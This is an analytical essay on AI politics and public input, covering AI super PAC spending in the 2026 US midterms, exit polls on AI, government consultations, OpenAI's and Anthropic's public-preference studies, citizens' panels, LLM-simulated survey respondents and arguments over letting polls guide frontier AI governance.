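The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first American congressional elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation. They spent through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

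| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal rules in place of state laws |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

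Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) analysed the groups' Federal Election Commission filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race.

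Spending on primaries makes sense for groups that want influence over legislators. Fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, many have never heard of the candidates, and in a safe seat the winner will almost certainly go to Congress. Defeating a candidate through heavy spending may also frighten legislators elsewhere. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of supporting AI regulation. In the sanction model's terms, the group was trying to raise the chance of defeat for anyone who sided with the majority on AI.

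Bores lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, although Public First had spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future only $8 million against him. He said afterwards that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the spending. Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

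| Race | AI's part in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Bores wrote the state's law on frontier AI | Bores lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Manny Rutinel, backed by Public First, campaigned on his work on state AI laws | Rutinel won |
| California, seat in the House | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
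| Montana's 1st District | A pro-industry committee spent more than $500,000 for the Republican, Aaron Flint, and a pro-regulation one opposed him | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | A pro-industry committee spent more than $300,000 for the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primary | Moskowitz won |

The AI industry's largest general-election bet was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's committees stepped in during the final weeks because Graham's seat already looked vulnerable, so their spending was probably a response to her troubles rather than the cause of them.

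Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and several others, spent more on the elections than the AI companies did. NDTV Profit put his spending at more than $445 million, and Mother Jones put it at $474 million. He spent roughly $224 million of that on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### How much AI weighed in the vote

Exit polls question voters as they leave polling stations, and now reach early voters by other means. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (Bolt, 2026) reports a national exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were an important factor in their vote. The figures were higher for corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war with Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues important.

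NBC's exit poll asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from a list of six that did not include AI. The same poll found that 44% voted partly to oppose Trump, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, but this doesn't show that AI influenced their choice of candidate.

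Groups that want politicians to campaign on the issue have published more dramatic numbers. Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, said a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in competitive races (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). AP-NORC's September poll of all adults, which asked about AI in general, had shown the parties almost level. The polls asked different groups different questions, so both results may be accurate, but a candidate who saw only the Hart poll would think AI was a far better issue for Democrats than one who saw only AP-NORC's.

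### Reading a candidate's win

Several winners had criticised the AI industry, and the industry's opponents quickly called the result a repudiation of it. Brad Carson of Public First said that Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". The main difficulty with that reading is that Democrats did well almost everywhere. Gina Hinojosa drew on unease about data centres in winning the governorship of Texas, but Democrats also won nearly every other statewide race there. In *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, Edwards-Levy (2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump and divided over which issues matter most.

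Candidates also campaign on many issues at once. Andrews's technology programme in South Carolina included phone-free schools and better protection for children online, which a voter might like without any view on frontier models. Candidates' positions did not always match those of their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

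A better test would compare similar candidates in similar seats. Suppose Democrats who made AI central to their campaigns did 9 points better than their party had in 2024, and comparable Democrats who hardly mentioned it did 8 points better. AI would then account for about 1 point, and the national mood for the rest. This comparison would still mislead if the candidates who talked about AI were better campaigners, or ran in places where people were already angry about a data centre.

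### What officials have done since

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so its members have made promises and threats but have not yet voted. Miller and colleagues report that Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, called protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom Public First supported, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency standards. Jimmy Panetta of California, who had help from Leading the Future, said he had concerns about the technology but stressed American innovation and competitiveness.

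Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear "being on the wrong side of voters" on AI more than the industry's money. If he is right, the elections have changed how officeholders behave by changing what they expect from the next one, even though nobody can show that AI decided many races. An exaggerated view of AI's role in the November results could influence them as much as an accurate one.

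Members of Congress who fear voters may still not pass a law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029. Members can therefore satisfy voters by proposing strict bills they know will fail. This makes hearings, subpoenas and recorded votes on specific rules better evidence of changed behaviour than statements.

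### What governments did when they asked for comments

Governments can also ask the public about AI by publishing a proposal and inviting written comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations. The United States asked about models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can run them. Colombia asked about a national plan for ethical AI, and Australia asked how to make AI safe and responsible.

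| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Roughly one response for every | 1 million people | 700,000 people | 50,000 people |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of published responses |
| Time to respond | Five weeks | Nine days | Nine weeks |
| What the government did with the answers | Said it had listened, without showing how | Said it had used them, but kept the draft's structure and content | Published a reply to specific concerns and set up a temporary expert group |

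Few people responded, partly because few heard about the consultations or could easily answer them. American officials announced theirs at think tanks in Washington and in the government's official journal, and asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened, but did not attach it to the announcement. It published the final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones, but the final plan did not identify any resulting changes.

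Australia made more effort. It held eleven round tables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and its reply in January 2024 linked public concerns to particular measures. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, since the expert group was a response to submissions calling for specialised oversight, although the group lasted only until September 2024.

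It is hard to tell from a consultation whether a government has responded to the public. People choose whether to comment, so their comments cannot show what the public as a whole wants. Anonymous American respondents, for example, strongly favoured open models, and the government's July 2024 report recommended against restricting them for the time being. Officials may have listened to those comments, or to technology companies and the government's own experts. Consultations are better for finding objections that officials had overlooked than for counting opinions, and a government can show it used one that way only by saying which comments changed its proposal.

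## Can surveys run by AI companies, or panels of informed citizens, stand in for a vote?

The governments that invited written comments on AI heard only from people who chose to write. Some AI companies have instead recruited a sample of people, asked them how a model should behave, and used the answers to revise its rules. Other organisers bring citizens together to study a question before answering it. Either method could stand in for a vote only if it gave people who didn't take part a reason to accept the result.

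### How OpenAI compared its rules with public preferences

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, the company was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study that compared public preferences with the Model Spec and led OpenAI to change the document.

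OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. They were not a random sample of the world's population, so no margin of error applies.

Each participant read 5 to 20 invented messages to a chatbot, on subjects where people disagree about the best reply. For each message, they ranked four possible replies, explained the ranking and scored criteria for a good reply. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

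That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the reasoning model interpreted the rules, so its judgments may have matched participants' partly because of that training. The figure also depends on which messages OpenAI chose.

Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. A reasoning model searched for new wording that would bring its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the answers and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want a careful reply to a user who hinted at suicide without mentioning it, a preference the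 automated method had missed.

OpenAI then held an internal review to decide what to adopt, and also considered its safety policy and product plans. The table draws on two brief summaries of the outcome, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
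| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Campaigns could target individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and better safeguards |

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica outside contexts such as art and science, but said the company was exploring how to allow it for adults. It also told models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user does not say so. This instruction fits what the researcher inferred from the study, but it may have had other origins.

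OpenAI had a fair reason to hesitate over the two proposals it did not adopt, because participants judged single replies without considering children's safety or what might happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. But OpenAI had designed the study that way, and it did not ask participants about those trade-offs afterward or check its final proposals with them.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings by analysing criteria that the same participants had written or rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Some popular criteria contradicted each other. For a user's question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless asked and to including relevant Islamic context.

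To test whether the criteria predicted preferences, the researchers had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the messages. People preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the order of the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, so they predicted the group's preferences better than individuals' preferences. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short list of compatible criteria for each message, and warned that it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. They released the data as a research tool and stressed that the criteria were not OpenAI's own views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a form of public feedback that the company is still investing in.

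### How Anthropic trained a model on rules from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let participants propose the rules themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

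Participants used Polis, an online system in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

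Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement to get a score called group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The score stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 90% of participants are in group A, and 98% of group A but only 40% of group B agree with a statement. Overall support is 92%, but the score is 0.98 × 0.40, or about 0.39. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both groups.

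They chose that number to keep the training comparable with Anthropic's, and had no theory of how much support a rule should have. The method also favours rules that hardly anyone opposes, so divisive questions tend to drop out. A vote is most useful on those questions, because it settles them when people still disagree.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such instructions to choose between pairs of replies, and further training makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

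About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias on all nine traits tested, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

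However, on political survey questions the public's model matched Americans' answers less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give an opinion, in keeping with the principles on impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's rules for chatbots without answering political questions as the public would.

The experiment could not show directly how closely either model followed its principles, and nobody asked participants what a model should do when two principles conflict. The experiment has had a small effect on products. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model.

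### A company that polls and a representative who polls

Elected representatives also choose what their pollsters ask, and they can ignore the answers. But their opponents can publish other polls, and voters can remove representatives at the next election. The public cannot vote out the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic for misjudging or disregarding public opinion.

The choice of question also matters more when a company alone controls the decision. OpenAI asked which replies people preferred, and Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot. Neither asked whether it should release its next model or how much it should spend on safety. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover organisational decisions, and that it could do harm if it distracted people from those decisions.

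Defenders of the companies can reply that customers, employees and regulators hold them to account. Customers can complain or leave. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying users within days because so many people objected. Employees have even more influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Protests from employees also led Greg Brockman to abandon his planned political donation in 2026. Regulators can investigate a company, and a company with a bad reputation can lose customers and staff.

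These pressures are real, but they don't give the public a say. Customers have influence because they pay, but a cyberattack by an AI model can harm people who have never used one. Employees may want something different from what the public wants. In 2023 they overruled a board whose formal duty was to humanity, not to investors. Regulators act for the public, but they get their authority from elected governments, so the pressure they put on companies depends on votes.

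Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies should nonetheless share some decisions with the public. They think the moral case is strongest when a decision burdens other people who cannot easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. One of their examples is setting safety thresholds for releasing a model. They reject leaving such decisions to government regulation because companies know more about their models, can act faster and operate across borders. Those are good reasons for a company to consult people, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check what the company does with the answers.

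### How much power the exercises handed over

Ovadya and colleagues propose six Democracy Levels for grading how far an organisation has transferred a decision to a public process.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | A company writes its own rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies; Meta's Community Forums |
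| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation uses a preset procedure to amend or veto it | None of the exercises described here |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | A binding referendum called by a government |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when certain conditions are met | A citizens' initiative |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | A constitution that citizens control |

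Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1, and Anthropic's exercise "arguably" there too. They do not grade OpenAI's study, but it fits their definition of L1 because OpenAI interpreted the results and decided what to adopt. They do not grade the examples of government votes either, so those levels are also inferred from their definitions.

Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had decided in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the statements. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3. But Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision, because a binding process may commit everyone to a mistake if participants are unrepresentative or badly informed. They grade the quality of a process separately, including whether participants had the relevant information and whether outsiders can check what happened. Meta's Oversight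 Board, for example, makes binding L4 decisions about individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public.

Facebook's experience shows that a high level can mean little if the company writes the rules. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its terms if a proposal attracted more than 7,000 comments, and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of active users took part, which was formally L4. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the threshold was around 300 million. The company treated the result as advisory and abolished the system. Users could make some decisions but could not protect the process, which would have required L5.

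In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that AI companies consult the public on questions they find awkward, such as how a chatbot should present disputed views, while keeping control of releases and profits. He thinks many people who work on these consultations sincerely want to make AI more democratic but have adopted an idea of democracy that leaves out politics. In real democracies, in his view, organised groups fight over power and resources, and elections and laws keep the fight peaceful.

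Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished between resembling people and acting on their behalf. A sample that resembles the public can provide information about it, but the public has not authorised the people in the sample to decide anything and cannot hold them responsible afterwards. The group has probably broken up by the time anyone hears its conclusions. *AI and democratic publics*, the essay by Farrell and Hahrie Han on which this argument is based, proposes that researchers pay less attention to random selection and discussion, and more to the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

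Farrell's criticism resembles Blumer's 1948 complaint that polls leave out organised groups. It accurately describes the company exercises, which were all advisory and dealt with how products behave. It is less fair to Ovadya and colleagues, who want the public to have a say in releases and in how companies govern themselves. Their proposal is difficult in practice because companies would have to give up power voluntarily, and they have the most reason to keep control of the most valuable decisions.

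### What happens when people study the question first

Company surveys and ordinary polls are also weak because most participants know little about the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a remedy. Organisers first survey a random sample of the public and invite the same people to a meeting, often over a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers setting out the main arguments on each side. They discuss these in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and then answer the original questionnaire again.

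Participants don't have to reach agreement. Their second set of answers is meant to show what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn about the issue. This directly addresses nonattitudes, because people who had no opinion at the start have time to form one.

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls because the state required them to consult customers when planning future supply. Roughly 200 customers took part in each. Averaged over the eight polls, the share willing to pay more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies bought more wind power, and in 1999 the legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009. The polls were only part of the reason the industry grew, since strong winds and federal tax credits also helped.

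The Texas polls are a more promising precedent for AI companies than a survey a company runs for itself. The state made the utilities consult their customers and could review the resulting plans. The question also included the cost to the customer, which most polls on AI leave out.

In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method for Meta, running a Community Forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Afterwards, participants were somewhat more positive about AI's effect on society. Majorities thought it acceptable for chatbots to imitate people and to use past conversations to improve their replies, as long as users knew. These results might reasonably guide chatbot design, but they are of little use for decisions about dangerous capabilities or the pace of development, because Meta did not ask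 about those.

Two British citizens' juries, reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021), show more clearly what discussion can add. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. They favoured accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll on whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have found a large majority in favour without revealing this distinction. But 36 people are too few to estimate how the whole country would divide.

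It is also hard to know why people change their minds in these meetings. They may have learned something, followed confident speakers, or responded to how the briefing papers framed the issue. A comparison group that answers both questionnaires without attending can rule out the effect of outside events, but not the influence of the organisers. That influence is a particular concern when a company pays for a meeting about its own product.

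### Do other citizens have a reason to defer?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that other citizens have no good reason to let a panel decide for them, even if its discussion was fair and its members learned a great deal. Organisers choose participants because they resemble the public, but the participants are then meant to study the issue and change their minds. Once they do, their opinions no longer resemble the public's, so the panel can't claim both to speak for the public as it is and to know better than the public does.

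Suppose 60 of a panel's 100 members oppose a proposal at the start, but after a weekend of discussion 70 support it. If none of the original supporters switched, 30 of the 60 opponents changed their minds and 30 did not. A woman who opposes the proposal and was not on the panel can't tell whether the discussion would have changed her mind. If she obeys the panel anyway, she is deferring blindly to people she did not choose and cannot remove.

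Lafont's objection is about self-government as well as uncertainty. Even if the woman would have changed her mind, nobody has yet given her the reasons that might persuade her. Lafont thinks laws should reflect the views citizens actually hold, and that reformers who disagree with the public must try to convince it. She thinks panels can help with this by challenging majority opinion, drawing attention to neglected problems and providing arguments that others can use.

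One reply is that citizens already defer to others, since few people study every issue and most take advice from parties, campaign groups or knowledgeable friends. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in a 2015 article that a citizens' panel may deserve more trust than these sources because its members have no career or donors to protect. Lafont answers that people choose a party whose aims they share and can stop supporting it, but have no such connection with a panel picked by lot, whose members may not share their values.

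Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, compares citizen panels with legislatures in *Open Democracy* (2020). Elected politicians also make laws that bind people who had no part in writing them, and in practice only a small, unusual group can win office. Choosing panel members by lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving. This is a strong reply to the view that elections are fair simply because anyone can stand. It doesn't fully answer the objection about control, because voters can remove a legislature that goes wrong, but a panel has usually disbanded by then.

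Another reply accepts most of Lafont's argument and has the panel advise voters, who still make the decision. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters study a ballot measure for several days and write a page of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. People who read it can follow the panel, disagree with it or just use the information. Those who follow the panel aren't deferring blindly, because they can see its reasons.

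When a panel's recommendation has gone to a vote, voters have not always agreed with it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country should allow abortion, and 66% of voters removed the constitutional ban the next year. In Ontario, an assembly of 103 citizens voted by 94 to 8 for a new electoral system in 2007, but about 63% of voters then chose to keep the old one. This shows that a panel's near-unanimous choice can be a bad guide to what the public will accept. Many Ontario voters knew little about the assembly, so the result does not show that they weighed its reasons and rejected them.

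Lafont's objection is therefore strong against a panel that replaces a vote, but much weaker against one that advises voters or legislators. An AI company that follows a panel's advice may make better decisions than it would have made alone, but it still can't claim that the public consented to them.

### Can a language model answer for the public?

Some researchers have gone further and replaced the participants with simulations. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of real survey respondents and asked how each had voted in recent presidential elections. Its answers correlated with people's reported votes at 0.90 or more. But the descriptions included party loyalty, which alone predicts most Americans' votes.

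Detailed interviews make the simulations better. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted their answers to a long social survey. The predictions matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later. But the method required interviewing a thousand real people first, so it extended a survey rather than replacing one.

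Averages can also hide serious errors. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to imitate respondents rating various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real Americans, but the simulated respondents varied too little, the links between their traits and their opinions were often wrong, and the same instructions gave different results a few months later. These studies used models that are now old, and current ones may do better. But any model has the least relevant data on new questions, which are the ones a legislator or company most needs to ask people about.

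Better predictions would not have the authority of a vote. Even a perfect forecast of an election would not entitle the predicted winner to take office before anyone had voted. Voters might still change their minds, and the right to decide is theirs even if they don't. A simulated citizen cannot object to the question, organise against the result or hold anyone responsible for it.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions because some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and automating them would lose that value even if the outcome stayed the same. It argues that the models hold more promise for strengthening the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form political communities. Similarly, a company or government could use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before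 it surveys real people.

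## Should polls steer the governance of frontier AI as they steer representatives?

Hardly anyone wants polls to bind a government. When a reader asked the data journalist G. Elliott Morris whether Congress should have to legislate whenever reliable polls show a large majority for a policy, Morris advised against it. He wrote that propaganda might mislead the public, or that the policy might require more knowledge than most people have. He thinks polls should inform decisions but not determine them. How much weight officials should give a nonbinding poll depends on what they use it for.

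Polls could steer the governance of frontier AI in four ways. They can put AI on the agenda, prompting legislators to hold hearings or draft bills. They can rule out an option by showing that the public will not accept it. For example, in a July 2023 poll that Axios reported, 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, which counts against leaving safety to the companies. Legislators can also use polls to choose between specific rules, such as a licence for developers or stricter liability for harm. And politicians or campaigners can cite a poll to justify a decision they have already made.

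The historian Timothy Burke, in *Of Course Ganz Is Right About Polls*, argues that people in politics mostly use polls to justify themselves and find excuses to dismiss results they dislike. For example, Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated, lists favorable surveys in its *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), including one in which three out of four voters doubted the argument for racing China. An opponent of regulation could reply with the CBS News poll of September, in which most Americans thought their country must develop AI faster than China. Citing a poll to justify a decision already made is honest only if the opposite result would have changed the decision.

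Representatives use polls in all four ways, knowing that voters can remove them from office. Regulators and company boards face no election, so a poll gives them the same information with much less pressure to act on it.

### The case for following polls

Frontier AI could harm people who never chose to use it, which is the best reason to ask them what they want. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023) argues that a few chief executives decided for everyone else that smarter-than-human AI should exist. In the poll it describes, 63% of American voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent such AI. People who bear a risk have a claim to be heard on whether it is acceptable, though bearing it doesn't teach them how to reduce it. Airline passengers, for example, can reasonably demand safer aircraft without knowing how often a mechanic should inspect the engines.

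Polls are also quicker than elections. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and finished it in 2024, and ChatGPT came out in between. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that people became less accepting of AI between 2022 and 2023, so legislators who relied on surveys taken at the start of the process had outdated information by the end.

But frequent polls help only if public opinion responds to what the technology can do. Pew found Americans no more concerned about AI in June 2026 than in August 2023, despite the progress in between. Asking that question every month would have given legislators almost no information about whether the danger had grown.

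Elections also reveal little about what voters want on a subject that candidates avoid. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety rules, argued in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* that voters in both parties would accept limits on AI that politicians had been slow to take up. This argument weakened as data centres became prominent in major races, which the Los Angeles Times noted before the 2026 elections. It still applies to rules on the models themselves, which were central to only a few campaigns. But candidates may avoid discussing those rules because so few people base their votes on them.

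Gallup's old argument that polls offset organised interests has new supporters. The AI Policy Institute announced at its launch that it would poll frequently and offer policymakers proposals that addressed the public's concerns. Its director, Daniel Colson, says in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that leaders can decide against their constituents' wishes but should know what those wishes are.

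Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* argues that polls could embolden policymakers to resist the industry. It notes that OpenAI had publicly asked for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken it. In the same article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies also use a subtler tactic, asking for rules only on models above some threshold, which leaves out everything they already sell.

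West's example shows the limit of polls as a counterweight to lobbyists. A legislator can learn from a poll that most people want regulation, even when lobbyists claim otherwise, but not where the threshold should be. A lobbyist who gets to set the threshold may not mind losing the argument over whether to regulate.

### Answers that cost nothing

*Why Policymakers Should Ignore Public Opinion Polls*, by the political scientist Robert Weissberg (2001), makes the fullest case against letting issue polls guide policy. Weissberg distinguished wishes, preferences and policy choices. A wish, such as a world without pollution, may be impossible to grant. A preference is for something the government could do. Making a policy choice also requires considering the price, the risks, other uses for the money and the second-best option that might have to do. Weissberg argued that polls record wishes and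 preferences, while officials have to make policy choices.

The libertarian Cato Institute published the paper, and most of its examples concern welfare spending, but several apply to AI. In 1996 the federal government spent $336.6 billion on health care. Weissberg imagined a woman who thinks it spends $100 billion and wants to triple that, and a man who thinks it spends a trillion and wants to halve that. She tells the pollster "increase", though the $300 billion she wants is less than the government already spends. He says "reduce", though he wants $500 billion. Similarly, someone who asks for more regulation of AI may not know that California already makes the largest developers publish safety plans, and might be satisfied with that.

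His most striking evidence comes from an ABC News poll of April 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. In that poll, 57% favoured sending troops if the bombing failed. Support fell by 13 points, to 44%, when the pollsters mentioned "some casualties", and by another 18 points, to 26%, when they mentioned a thousand.

Some AI polls do include tradeoffs. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 survey in which 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. That summer the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still supported all five proposals tested for regulating AI in the United States. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely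 voters had to choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative offered.

These results are the best reply to Weissberg, because people still supported caution when they heard an argument against it or had to give something up. But "slower progress" is about as vague as "some casualties". A question that named a two-year wait for a cancer drug, or a Chinese lead in military AI, would be closer to one that named a thousand casualties. Legislators need to know whether people would still support caution if the costs were that specific.

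Weissberg doubted that better polls could solve the problem. He considered two such methods too expensive for pollsters and too tiring for respondents. In contingent valuation, respondents study one project in detail, learn how much it would add to their taxes and say whether they would pay. In the "budget pie", they divide a fixed sum among services. He estimated that a high-quality survey could easily cost more than $100,000.

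Groups that can spend tens of millions of dollars on an election can afford a good survey, so expense is a poor reason to give up on AI polling. The burden on respondents is a harder problem. In one budget-pie study that Weissberg cites, only about half of low-income participants could complete a version with three parts. A poll this demanding may lose or confuse the people whom lobbyists already neglect.

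His criticism applies equally to polls that favour the industry. People who say America should lead the world in AI are also expressing a wish if the question doesn't mention accidents. Officials who ignored every poll would still have to make the trade-offs, with less idea of how the public would make them.

### Expertise, wording and people abroad

When a poll shows that most people want AI safety, regulators still have to decide which tests a model should pass and how to check that a developer ran them properly. Those decisions need technical knowledge that most people, including most legislators, lack. But Aaronson and Moreno point out that the experts whom governments consult often have a direct interest in whether and how AI is regulated.

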